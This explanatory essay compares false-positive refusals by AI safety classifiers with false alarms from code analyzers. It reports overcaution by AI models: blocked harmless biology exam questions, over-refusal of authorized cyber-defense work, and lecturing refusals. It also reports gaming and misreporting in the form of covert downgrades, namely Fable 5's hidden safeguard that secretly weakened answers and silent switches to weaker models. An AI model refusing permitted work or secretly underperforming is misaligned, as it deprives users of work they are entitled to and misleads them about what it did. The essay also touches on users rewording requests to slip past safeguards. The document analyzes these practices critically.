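Users can object to a refusal without knowing the scope, and even someone who asks for help with ransomware doesn't want to be refused. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who complained that Fable 5 "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even a request to read a blog post. Anthropic would probably agree that these refusals were wrong, since its list puts news about cyberattacks under benign use, but it would not agree with the consultant.

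Google counts a warning as an effective false positive if it leads to no positive action. This definition can't be applied to refusals unchanged, because a malicious user never takes positive action after a correct refusal, so the refusal would count as false. A check that stopped every attack and never refused an honest user would have an effective false-positive rate of 100%.

Counting a reworded request as positive action would make the measure worse. An honest user may reword a request to clarify its purpose, but an attacker may do so to disguise it. If the disguise worked, the original refusal would be recorded as a success. Someone other than the user therefore has to judge what the answer could have been used for and how likely each use was.

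Developers and users also see different mixtures of right and wrong results. A developer's code contains both real faults and sound lines that trigger false alarms, so the developer can estimate the analyzer's error rate. A user who sends only harmless requests sees only wrong refusals, even if 90% of the assistant's refusals are right, because the right ones go to other people. This user can notice how often the assistant refuses, but not what share of all its refusals are justified. A 10% limit on the share of refusals that are wrong may therefore do less to keep honest users' trust than a 10% limit on false alarms does to keep developers' trust.

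### Forty-three blocked exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* illustrates these differences with a small test from June 2026. Its author sent 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, separately to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The prompt asked only for the letter of the right answer. Fable's classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%.

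| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One blocked biology question was about giraffes and natural selection, and one blocked medicine question was about how long muscles take to rebuild an energy store after hard exercise. The author sent the same questions in the same way to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answered all 120, so neither the questions nor the testing program can explain the blocks.

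The test is too small to give precise rates. A classifier that blocked 80% of high-school biology questions would still block all of a random 15 about one time in 28. Finding no blocks among the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics doesn't rule out a true rate of up to about 6%. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample. Anthropic can change the classifier at any time, too. The overall figure of 36% mostly reflects the choice of subjects, and would have been lower with more mathematics and less biology.

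How many of the 43 blocks were wrong depends on whose standard is used. A benchmark author would count all of them, because the questions come from published exams and are harmless. The person who ran the test assumed that the classifier was aimed at virology, so they expected blocks there but considered blocks on high-school biology a mistake. By this standard, 32 of the 105 questions outside virology were wrongly blocked, or 30%. Anthropic had said at launch that Fable would pass on most requests about biology and chemistry, so by its standard most of the 43 blocks were intended.

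The classifier blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, but it could still block security work frequently. These exam questions test knowledge of security, while users often ask for work on real code.

Anthropic reported at launch that the classifier acted in under 5% of sessions on average, which doesn't contradict the test. If 40 out of 1,000 sessions are about biology, and the classifier acts in all of those and no others, the average is 4%. A biology teacher will find the model almost useless for lessons, even though a lawyer may never learn that it has a classifier.

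The average rate of wrong refusals across all users is a poor guide to who will be annoyed. Google checks each new analyzer against the 10% limit separately, which suggests a better approach. An operator could do the same for each classifier and subject, so that millions of sessions about recipes and spreadsheets without wrong refusals don't hide a classifier that blocks every question about high-school biology.

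### A million requests

A 10% limit on wrong refusals is much harder to meet than a 10% limit on wrong warnings, because harmful requests are presumably much rarer than faults in code. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000,000 requests and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its check catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a check like this would do well in most tests.

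The assistant correctly refuses 950 harmful requests. It also refuses 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990, so 91% of its 10,940 refusals are wrong.

To bring that share down to 10%, the operator could allow only one wrong refusal for every nine right ones. That is about 106 in total, or one in about 9,500 harmless requests. The check would have to make about 95 times fewer errors on harmless requests while still catching as many harmful ones. Coverity's looser limit of 20% doesn't help much, since it allows about 238 wrong refusals, or one in 4,200 harmless requests.

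In general, if d is the largest acceptable share of wrong refusals, r the share of harmful requests that the check catches and b the base rate, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is

[d / (1 − d)] × [rb / (1 − b)].

The base rate matters most. With d at 10% and r at 95%, the limit changes as follows.

| Harmful requests | Share of refusals that are wrong if the check refuses 1% of harmless requests | Wrong refusals allowed per million requests | Highest acceptable false-positive rate |
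|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 1,056 | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 106 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 11 | 1 in 95,000 |

Code analyzers can meet the 10% limit more easily. If 50 of 1,000 functions are faulty and an analyzer finds 40 of them, it can wrongly flag about one in 210 sound functions and stay within the limit. The assistant's check can wrongly flag harmless requests at only about 1/44 of that rate, solely because harmful requests are rarer than faulty functions.

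Deterring attackers can also raise a check's share of wrong refusals. Suppose a check just meets the limit, with 950 right refusals and 106 wrong ones, and half of the attackers then give up. The right refusals fall to 475, but honest users are refused as often as before, so the wrong ones stay at about 106 and their share rises from 10% to 18%. An operator that judged its check only by this share might weaken it just when it was deterring the most attacks.

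The limit is easier to meet in a narrow field where harmful requests are concentrated. If all 1,000 harmful requests are among 20,000 about cybersecurity, and the check applies only to those 20,000, the 106 permitted errors are spread over 19,000 harmless requests. The check can wrongly refuse one in 180 of them. This is a much more realistic target for a classifier, but all the errors affect people who work in security.

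### From requests to sessions

Even a low rate of wrong refusals can add up over a long conversation. If a check wrongly refuses 0.1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, the chance of no wrong refusals in a session of 50 harmless requests is 0.999^50, or about 95.1%. About 4.9% of such sessions would therefore contain at least one.

| Harmless requests sent | At 0.1% per request | At 1 in 9,500 per request |
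|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |

The bottom row might represent a month of regular use. Even at the strict rate that the 10% limit requires, one in ten regular users would get a wrong refusal that month, and at a rate of 0.1%, most would.

Longer tasks make this worse. An assistant working as an agent may call the model hundreds of times to finish one job, and each call is another chance for an error. At an error rate of 0.1% per call, 39% of jobs with 500 calls would have at least one error. According to the write-up of the exam-question test, Claude Code reported a blocked question as an error, and one such error in part of a job can stop the whole job.

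In practice the errors aren't independent. Anthropic explains that Fable's checks review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless passage that triggers the classifier once may trigger it again while it stays in the conversation, concentrating the errors in fewer sessions. At an error rate of 0.1% per request, 1,000 sessions of 50 requests produce 50 wrong refusals. If these come five to a session, they affect only ten sessions, or 1%, but each of those ten users is refused five times. A rate per session would make this check look better than one with scattered errors, even if both had the same rate per request.

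Comparing session rates also requires knowing how long the sessions are. If a check acts in 5% of sessions and its actions are independent, it acts on about 0.5% of requests when sessions have 10 requests, but on about 0.1% when they have 50.

### How near the published rates come

The published rates for 2025 and 2026 use so many different units that none can be compared directly with a limit of one wrong refusal in 9,500 harmless requests, or about 0.01%.

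| Source | Date | Figure | Unit | Includes correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, earlier system | 2025 | 0.38% | All live traffic | Yes |
| Cunningham and colleagues, new system | December 2025 | 0.05% | All queries | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 | June 2026 | Under 5% | Sessions | Yes |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | June 2026 | 36% | Harmless exam questions | No |
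| Qi and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 4% to 31% | Harmless look-alikes | No |
| Anthropic, biology | August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Fallbacks, compared with before | Yes |

The closest figure is the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for a classifier covering only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That rate amounts to 500 refusals per million queries, and at least 450 of them would have to be correct to meet the 10% limit. This is possible if one query in 2,000 is a real attempt to get help with such weapons. If only one in 100,000 is, at most ten of the 500 refusals can be correct, so at least 98% are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many refusals were justified.

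The new design may also explain less of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% than it seems to. Cunningham and colleagues measured a classifier system of the earlier type for comparison, and it refused only 0.073% of production traffic.

Fable 5's rate at launch is further from the limit. If sessions averaged 50 requests and fallbacks were independent, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would mean about 1,000 per million requests. This is close to the 1,056 refusals that the example above allows, but 950 of those would have to be correct. Anthropic had set the classifier to trigger a fallback on most requests about biology and chemistry, including homework, so it is very unlikely that nine in ten fallbacks stopped something harmful.

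The relative figures can't show whether a check meets any limit, because an 85% cut can leave a high or low rate. They can also combine better accuracy with a change in what the check is meant to block. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says both that its new cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer false positives and that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Interventions include correct ones, and they fell partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software flaws, which it used to block on purpose.

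Estimating wrongful refusals in ordinary use from a benchmark rate also requires knowing how often users send requests like those in the benchmark. Suppose one harmless request in 1,000 resembles a benchmark prompt and the model never refuses any others. At its XSTest rate, Qwen3-8B would wrongly refuse about 40 requests per million, well within the limit of 106. At its OR-Bench rate, it would refuse about 306, nearly three times the limit. Whether it met the limit would therefore depend on which benchmark better resembles what users ask.

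Most benchmarks are also too small to test such a strict limit. A model that refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still have a true refusal rate of up to 1.2% on similar prompts, more than 100 times the limit. A tester would have to send about 28,000 typical harmless requests and get no refusals to show with 95% confidence that a model wrongly refuses fewer than one in 9,500.

An operator can find out much more easily by examining the refusals themselves. If it drew 400 refused requests at random and had people judge them, it could estimate the share that were wrong to within about three percentage points when the true share is near 10%. The judges would still have to agree on cases like the consultant's, and the operator would need permission to read the conversations. Google does essentially the same thing when it samples an analyzer's warnings before launch, and the operator's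 result would be in the same unit as the 10% limit. None of the rates above comes from such a count.

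## Warnings, hard stops and switches to a weaker model

The harm from a false alarm depends on how much it disrupts the work. A developer can skip a mistaken comment in seconds, but a false error that stops a program from building delays all the other work. Refusals vary just as widely, from a full answer with an added caution to an error that makes a chain of programs fail.

### When an alarm stops the build

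A compiler translates code into a form that a machine can run. When it finds suspicious code, it can print a warning and carry on, or report an error and stop. Google's C++ compiler team found that developers ignored the warnings, according to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, so it made new checks report errors instead. Before turning on each check, the team ran it over Google's entire codebase, refined it and fixed every existing case, so that no one's program suddenly stopped building.

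Google then did the same for Java. Its first Java check catches a mistake like this one:

```java
checkNotNull("The lunchbox is missing", lunchbox);
```

The function should stop the program if its first argument is missing, and use the second as the error message. Here the programmer has swapped them, so the function tests the message, which is always there, and doesn't stop the program when the lunchbox is missing. Nobody has a good reason to write this line, so the check can stop the build with almost no risk of blocking sound code.

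Google sets different criteria for errors and for comments that appear while colleagues review a change. Both have to be easy to understand.

| | Error that stops the build | Comment during code review |
|---|---|---|
| Effective false positives | None | Up to 10% |
| Fix | Easy, with an automatic fix if possible | May take more time and thought, but the comment should explain how |
| Subject | Only incorrect code | Anything that could significantly improve the code, including style |

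Google can allow more false warnings during review because developers don't expect every comment from a reviewer to be right. They are also more willing to think about tidiness then. A warning about code that never runs is useful in a finished change, but it gets in the way of a developer who has temporarily disabled part of a program to find a bug.

A review comment puts more pressure on the author than a compiler warning does. The reviewer sees it too, can click "Please fix", and usually withholds approval until the author has dealt with it. By January 2018, Google's C++ and Java builds showed no compiler warnings by default, and every finding was either an error or a review comment.

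Google had already tried gentler methods. In 2006 it ran the analyzer FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few developers used. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 of the tool's warnings. They filed bug reports for 44% of these warnings, but only 16% led to a fix. Many of the others were real bugs that weren't worth fixing. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* reports that Facebook's developers likewise ignored Infer's nightly results but fixed most of the problems it raised during code review.

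Timing may not explain all of that difference. In a Google survey, developers called 74% of the problems that stopped a build "real problems", but only 21% of those found in code already in use. According to Google, this was because testing and review had removed most of the serious bugs from the older code. Infer's nightly runs also covered old code, so developers may have ignored the findings from those runs partly because the bugs mattered less.

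Google's experience supports the prediction that people tolerate fewer mistakes from hard stops than from warnings. But it also suggests that people tolerate mistaken warnings partly because they don't read them.

### What a flagged user receives

AI companies can respond to a flagged request in at least six ways. The API in the last row is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model.

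| Response | What the user gets | What the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a caution | The full answer and a warning | The warning |
| Partial answer | Some of the help requested | Often that something is missing |
| Visible fallback | An answer from a weaker model | That the model changed |
| Hidden downgrade | A deliberately weakened answer | Nothing, except perhaps lower quality |
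| Full refusal | No help, sometimes with a reason | The refusal |
| API error | No answer, and possibly a stopped program | An error code, if the program shows it |

An answer with a caution resembles a compiler warning, since the user can ignore it. A full refusal is closer to an error that stops the build. Google's system has no equivalent of a hidden switch to a weaker model, which would be like a compiler that deleted the suspicious lines without reporting it and built the rest.

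The same flag can have different effects depending on how someone uses the model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Fable 5's fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. Through the API, flagged requests got no answer unless the customer had turned the fallback on. Even in Claude Code, the switch appeared in a log entry separate from the answer, so a program that read only the answers would not detect it, though a person watching the screen might see it.

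Errors can do more damage than refusals in a chat. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that for some customers an error can arrive after the model has sent part of its answer. If a company hasn't given each user a separate identifier, repeated flags can also lead OpenAI to suspend the whole company's access, so mistaken flags on one engineer's work could stop everyone else's. Even without a suspension, one error can halt a chain of agents, as the test with exam questions illustrated.

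A fallback avoids much of this damage if the weaker model can do the task. Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 on a set of graduate-level science questions with and without the fallback. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions, and 55.56% when Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure. Opus 4.8 had therefore correctly answered nearly 38% of the test questions.

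Fallbacks seem to help less on long tasks. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a test of extended computer work, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The rate was 17.6% for tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, though these may also have been harder.

The harm from a wrong fallback depends on the gap between the two models. Suppose Fable 5 would get 90 of 100 harmless requests right and Opus 4.8 would get 80. Wrongly refusing all 100 loses 90 right answers, while wrongly passing them to Opus loses only 10. By this measure, an operator could make nine times as many wrong fallbacks as wrong refusals and do the same harm. But if Opus would get only 10 right, the fallback would lose 80 right answers and be almost as bad as a refusal. People often pay for the strongest model because weaker ones can't do their work, and a fallback helps these people least.

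### Gentler refusals and partial answers

The wording of a refusal can also make it more or less annoying. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with 4%. In another 2% of cases, a safety filter returned only an API error, which Li and colleagues call "a maximally bare refusal".

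Most of the models justified their refusals by calling the request harmful or wrong rather than by citing a company rule. Li and colleagues argue that this blames the user. When the request is harmless, that blame makes the mistaken refusal worse. For example, a person who asks how to kill a Python process may get a lecture about violence instead of an answer.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with about 105 people in total, on how people judge different kinds of refusal. One experiment used requests that a model couldn't fulfil for technical reasons, and the other used requests that a policy ruled out. The replies either refused briefly without a reason, gave a factual explanation, offered an opinion or steered the person toward something else. People found the brief refusals more frustrating and less useful, appropriate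 and relevant than the other replies. They generally liked the replies that steered them toward something else.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Replies that gave general information but left out details someone could act on cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive for asking made hardly any difference to these reactions.

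These results favour partial answers, but both experiments measured what people thought of the replies, not whether they kept using the assistant. A reply can also seem considerate without being much use. If a nurse asks what dose of a drug is dangerous, general advice about storing medicines safely is politer than a refusal, but the nurse still has to look up the dose.

In 2025, OpenAI began training its models to give partial answers. It introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5, in which the model helps as much as it can without including dangerous details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how this works for cybersecurity. The model answers low-risk questions in full, but leaves out the risky part when answering high-risk dual-use ones. The consultant who wants to test a hospital's network might get an explanation of the flaw and how to patch it, but not the code to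 exploit it.

Safe completions can be hard to tell from a lack of ability. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.2 refused or gave a safe completion 30% of the time, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI says this explains an apparent dip in GPT-5.2's performance. Anyone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model knew less biology, and a user who gets a vague answer can easily make the same mistake.

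### Codex users get an older model

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model for which the company turned on its safeguards for high cybersecurity risk, although OpenAI had no definite evidence that the model was capable enough to pose that risk. A classifier picked out anything related to cybersecurity, and a second model rated how risky it was. OpenAI then sent some of the high-risk requests to a less capable model.

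OpenAI tuned these checks to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, and accepted that they would sometimes block low-risk work. It tested the second check on borderline cases and on attacks that an earlier version had missed. In that test, 63% of the prompts and 76% of the answers that the check flagged were not high-risk. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, these rates could be higher or lower in ordinary use. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned that OpenAI's safeguards might affect legitimate developers while the company adjusted them.

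A week after the release, a Codex subscriber noticed that the tool had become much slower during the afternoon and had a "very different feeling". They turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering instead of GPT-5.3-Codex. They posted the log on the forum Hacker News as *Ask HN* (2026) and complained that OpenAI had switched the model without notice. The log doesn't record the reason. They later wrote that the problem had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

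In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another user accused the company of locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity". The same post quotes what appears to be a statement from OpenAI that it planned to add notices throughout Codex to tell users about the switch to a weaker model. OpenAI had apparently begun rerouting requests while some versions of Codex still could not tell users.

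The mistaken flags continued into the spring. Vaughan's guide for developers, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, collects reports from people who were flagged while working on login code, handling cookies or debugging. In April, one user was flagged while tidying up the interface of their own program. An OpenAI representative thanked them and said the report would help tune the classifier.

According to Vaughan, repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests to an older model. A developer whose login code was wrongly flagged a few times could then get weaker answers about page layouts. By that time Codex displayed a notice, but it mentioned possible cybersecurity risk and warned only that responses "may take longer". A user who read it might expect a slower answer from the usual model, not an answer from an older one.

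The reports show that a fallback can annoy people as much as a refusal when they have to discover it themselves. The subscriber with the log lost time trying to work out what was wrong before they could complain about the weaker model. The reports don't show what share of the flags were wrong, or how many users had their requests rerouted, since people who noticed nothing had no reason to post.

### Anthropic's hidden safeguard

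Anthropic went further in June 2026 by giving Fable 5 a safeguard that users couldn't see. The company told users when the model's cybersecurity and biology safeguards switched them to Opus 4.8, but not when this one weakened answers to requests about developing advanced language models, such as how to build the systems that train them. According to the 319-page system card, Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, adjusting signals inside the model or applying a small amount of extra training. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

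Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Some critics objected to the rule itself as well as the secrecy. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for the same research it was hindering elsewhere.

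By the day after the launch, Anthropic had told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible, and it apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would get a reason for the refusal. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. Anthropic said that users who can see a safeguard act can keep trying different requests until one gets past it, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, and Anthropic could release it quickly with very few false positives.

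Anthropic therefore replaced the check with one that it expected to make more mistakes. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Willison welcomed the change, though he would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting these requests altogether.

mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, explains why a low error rate wasn't enough. A developer who gets a mistaken refusal can see it and find another way to do the work. A developer who gets a secretly weakened answer can't tell whether the safeguard has made a mistake, the problem is hard or the prompt was bad. They may spend days checking their own data, and they still pay full price for the answer.

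The hidden safeguard that caused this outcry affected less than a third as much traffic as the visible ones, which acted on perhaps 0.1% of requests if sessions averaged 50 requests. But the outcry is weak evidence of how many errors users will tolerate, because many of the critics did the kind of work that Anthropic meant to restrict. They were angry about the policy before anyone had shown that it had weakened an answer by mistake.

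### Does a softer response raise tolerance?

Softer responses seem to raise tolerance when users can see what has happened. In the experiments, people preferred a partial answer or an explanation to a flat refusal, and the Vals AI scores show that a fallback can preserve most of an answer's value. This fits Google's practice of allowing false positives in review comments that it wouldn't allow in errors.

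Users may complain less about hidden responses, such as an unannounced switch to a weaker model, but only because they don't know about them. Suppose a company wrongly refuses 1,000 requests and receives 50 complaints. It then replaces the refusals with hidden downgrades and receives five. The company has made just as many mistakes as before, but anyone who judged the check by its complaints would think it was making a tenth as many.

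Hiding a switch can also make people suspicious of good answers. After finding one switch, the Codex subscriber believed they could recognize the next by feel. But models sometimes give slow or poor answers for ordinary reasons, and users who know about hidden switches may blame a safeguard for those too. An operator that downgrades one answer in 3,000 could make users doubt many of the others.

OpenAI later tried a different approach with GPT-5.6. When a request needs an extra safety check, Codex tells the user that the answer will take longer. The user can wait for the chosen model or retry with a faster, weaker one called Luna. OpenAI says Codex won't silently switch models through this control. If the check finds that the answer is safe, a mistaken flag delays the answer but doesn't make it worse.

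Even a delay can become a burden. After several potentially risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check every request an account sends to the two GPT-5.6 models concerned, whatever the subject. If each check took 20 seconds, a developer who made 90 requests in a day would spend half an hour waiting. The user can at least see the delay and decide whether the stronger model is worth the wait, which the Codex subscriber could not do in February.

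## Loss of trust, suppressed warnings and requests for exceptions

Google tried three times to make the analyzer FindBugs part of its developers' daily work, and dropped the last attempt in 2011. In Google's own account, false alarms had a clear role only in the third failure, although people often blame them when an analyzer fails in this way.

### Three attempts to deploy FindBugs

The first attempt was the nightly dashboard, which few developers used although FindBugs had found hundreds of bugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* gives two reasons, neither about accuracy: the dashboard was separate from developers' usual tools, and they found it distracting to sort new warnings from old ones.

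In the second attempt, staff manually reviewed each night's new warnings and filed bug reports for the most important ones. The biggest test was a week-long review in May 2009.

| | Warnings | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| In the backlog | 9,473 | |
| Reviewed | 3,954 | 100% |
| Reported as bugs | 1,746 | 44% |
| Fixed | 640 | 16% |

At least 1,106 of the bug reports led to no fix. Most of these were probably about real bugs that weren't worth fixing, not false alarms, because an engineer had thought each one worth reporting. Google ended the attempt because sorting warnings by hand took too much work at its scale. Some of the 2,208 warnings that nobody reported were probably false alarms, but Google doesn't say how many.

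Unimportant warnings can far outnumber mistaken ones. In an earlier study, *Evaluating Static Analysis Defect Warnings On Production Software* (2007), Ayewah, Pugh and colleagues judged 379 FindBugs warnings about Sun's Java Development Kit. Only five came from a mistake by the analyzer, but another 160 pointed to faults that could never occur or would do little or no harm. For example, one line was meant to change the slashes in a folder name but discarded its own result, which only made a log message slightly wrong. Of the rest, 176 seemed likely to affect how the program worked, and 38 were serious.

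The share of false alarms therefore depends on what counts as one. It is 1% if only the analyzer's mistakes count and 44% if harmless faults count too. Some researchers count every warning that doesn't point to serious misbehaviour, which would make the share 90%. The 1% may be too low, since Pugh had helped create FindBugs, and Ayewah and colleagues accept that other people might classify some warnings differently.

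In Google's third attempt, FindBugs warnings appeared as comments during code review. Developers could suppress false alarms and hide low-confidence warnings. The system was meant to show only new problems but sometimes presented old ones as new. Google blames the failure on effective false positives, which made users lose confidence, and on the personal settings, which meant that people saw different results for the same code. For example, an author might have hidden a warning that the reviewer could still see.

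Even this attempt is weak evidence that errors destroy trust. Google doesn't report how many of the warnings that developers ignored were wrong, or how it measured confidence. Developers may have learned that the warnings were rarely worth reading, whether or not they were true.

Refusals can seem pointless in the same way. Suppose a parent asks which garden plants are poisonous, and an assistant refuses because a poisoner could use the list. The risk is real but tiny, and any garden centre can supply the same list. The parent will probably be as annoyed as if the assistant had misread the question.

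### Acting on alarms and relaxing without them

Researchers who study alarms in cockpits and control rooms distinguish compliance from reliance. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, such as leaving the building when the smoke detector goes off. Reliance means relaxing when there is no alarm, such as going to sleep without checking the kitchen. A developer complies with an analyzer by fixing what it flags, and relies on it by assuming unflagged code is sound.

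In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how an automatic aid's errors affect compliance (acting on its alarms) and reliance (trusting its silence). They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a simulated system with the aid's help. The aid tended to raise false alarms for some students and to miss problems for others. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, but false alarms reduced both and did more damage to overall performance. A likely explanation is that people notice false alarms and conclude that the aid works poorly, so they stop trusting its silence too.

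*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) measured how far compliance falls when many alarms are false. Alarms interrupted participants during a computer task, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About nine in ten participants responded at a rate that roughly matched the share of true alarms. This is a poor strategy if they can't tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who responds to a random quarter of the alarms will miss about three quarters of the real emergencies.

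Professionals don't always react this way. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens and colleagues, 2009) examined alerts about possible collisions at five American control centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, but the study found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more of the true ones. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, because they could see the aircraft on their screens.

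Developers can check a warning by reading the code, which puts them in a similar position to the controllers. A user often can't check a refusal, especially if the assistant gives no reason.

Users also can't choose whether to comply with a refusal, because the assistant has already withheld the answer. But wrong refusals can still change what users believe and what they ask.

Users who have been refused harmless requests may stop believing that a refusal indicates danger. Suppose someone asks how to make a stronger bathroom cleaner from bleach and vinegar, which give off poisonous chlorine gas when mixed. If the assistant refuses without explaining why, a user who trusts its refusals may guess that the mixture is dangerous. A user who was refused a list of garden plants the day before may assume that this is another mistake and mix the two anyway. The refusal would have protected this user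 if they had trusted it, so the loss of trust does direct harm. An explanation would help much more than a bare refusal, because the user could check it.

Users may also stop asking questions. Suppose a pharmacist needs two minutes to write a question about drug interactions, and an answer would save ten minutes of searching. Asking is worthwhile if the chance of an answer is above 20%. A pharmacist who expects nine refusals in ten won't bother, even if the company has since improved the check and only one question in ten is now refused. Because they no longer ask, they won't discover the improvement.

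The company's records don't show the questions that people decided not to ask. If an assistant wrongly refuses 300 of 1,000 questions from pharmacists each month, and half of the pharmacists stop asking, the monthly count of wrong refusals falls to 150, even though the assistant still wrongly refuses 30% of the questions it receives.

The effect of wrong refusals on reliance is harder to predict. Some people may treat an answer as a sign that their plan is safe, reasoning that such a strict assistant would otherwise have refused. The experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley suggests that wrong refusals could instead make people doubt the assistant's judgment when it does answer.

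### What developers suppress

A developer who doesn't want to see a warning again can suppress it. In *Quieting the Static*, Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis (2023) studied suppressed warnings in 1,425 open-source Java projects that used FindBugs or its successor, SpotBugs. Developers had suppressed most kinds of warning at least once, but only a few kinds often.

Only a minor share of the suppressions were for false positives. In many other cases, developers left a real weakness in the code to be fixed later. Some suppressions resulted from misleading advice by the tool or from a developer's mistaken assumptions. The number of suppressions is therefore a poor measure of how often an analyzer is wrong. Similarly, not all of the warnings that Google's engineers left unfixed in 2009 were false.

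Even a justified suppression can hide a real fault later. Here is a shorter version of the function that divides a bill among the guests, with an invented suppression comment:

```python
def cost_per_guest(total, guests):
    return total / len(guests)  # analyzer: ignore division-by-zero
```

The comment suppressing the warning is reasonable as long as the rest of the program calls the function only after someone has booked. A year later, another developer lets hosts see the price before they invite anyone. The list can now be empty, which crashes the program, but the analyzer reports nothing because the comment is still there. Without a warning to remind them, nobody is likely to reconsider the comment before the crash.

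The damage also depends on how much a suppression covers. Suppose a rule produces 20 warnings, 15 of them false. If a developer suppresses those 15 one at a time, the five real ones stay visible. Turning off the whole rule saves a few minutes but hides all 20 warnings and every fault the rule would have found in future code.

### Stating one's authority

Developers can turn off a code analyzer's warning by adding a suppression comment. The nearest equivalent for users of an AI assistant is to explain why their request is legitimate, for example by saying that they are responsible for the network they want to protect. In a study published in March 2026, requests that included a statement of authority were refused more often.

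*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) used 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which teams of American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organizers authorize all of this work, so the researchers treated every request as legitimate and every refusal as wrong. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. A program searched each reply for typical refusal phrases and each request for statements of authority and words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" and "payload".

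| Conversations | Counted as refusals |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With a statement of authority | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| With words associated with attacks | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With both a statement of authority and such words | 50.0% |

Claude had the highest rate at 19.5%, followed by GPT-4o at 10.2% and Llama at 6.6%. The rates also varied by task. They were zero for reading logs, 34.3% for analyzing malware and 43.8% for hardening systems against attack.

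Students may have mentioned their authority mostly when asking for something risky, which would explain the higher refusal rate even if the statements had no effect. To test this, Campbell and colleagues had a language model rewrite the requests without the statements, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the statements caused some of the refusals. But their published example of a rewrite also changes the stated purpose of the request, which may account for part of the drop.

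The effect also rests on few cases. The published rates imply that only about 130 to 140 of the 2,390 conversations contained a statement of authority, so the drop after rewriting amounts to around 11 refusals. The 50% refusal rate seems to come from about ten conversations, five of which ended in refusal.

The program that searched for refusals also counted too many. Three of the researchers read 200 of the replies and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. These 200 can't have been typical, because the program counted only 12.2% overall, so the comparison doesn't give the true rate. One cause of the overcounting is that the program treated phrases such as "potentially malicious" as signs of refusal, though a helpful reply about malware could easily contain them. This may partly explain the high rate for malware analysis.

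The search for statements of authority was rough too. It counted "authorized" and "blue team", the usual name for defenders, but also "our network" and "competition", which a student might use without claiming to have permission.

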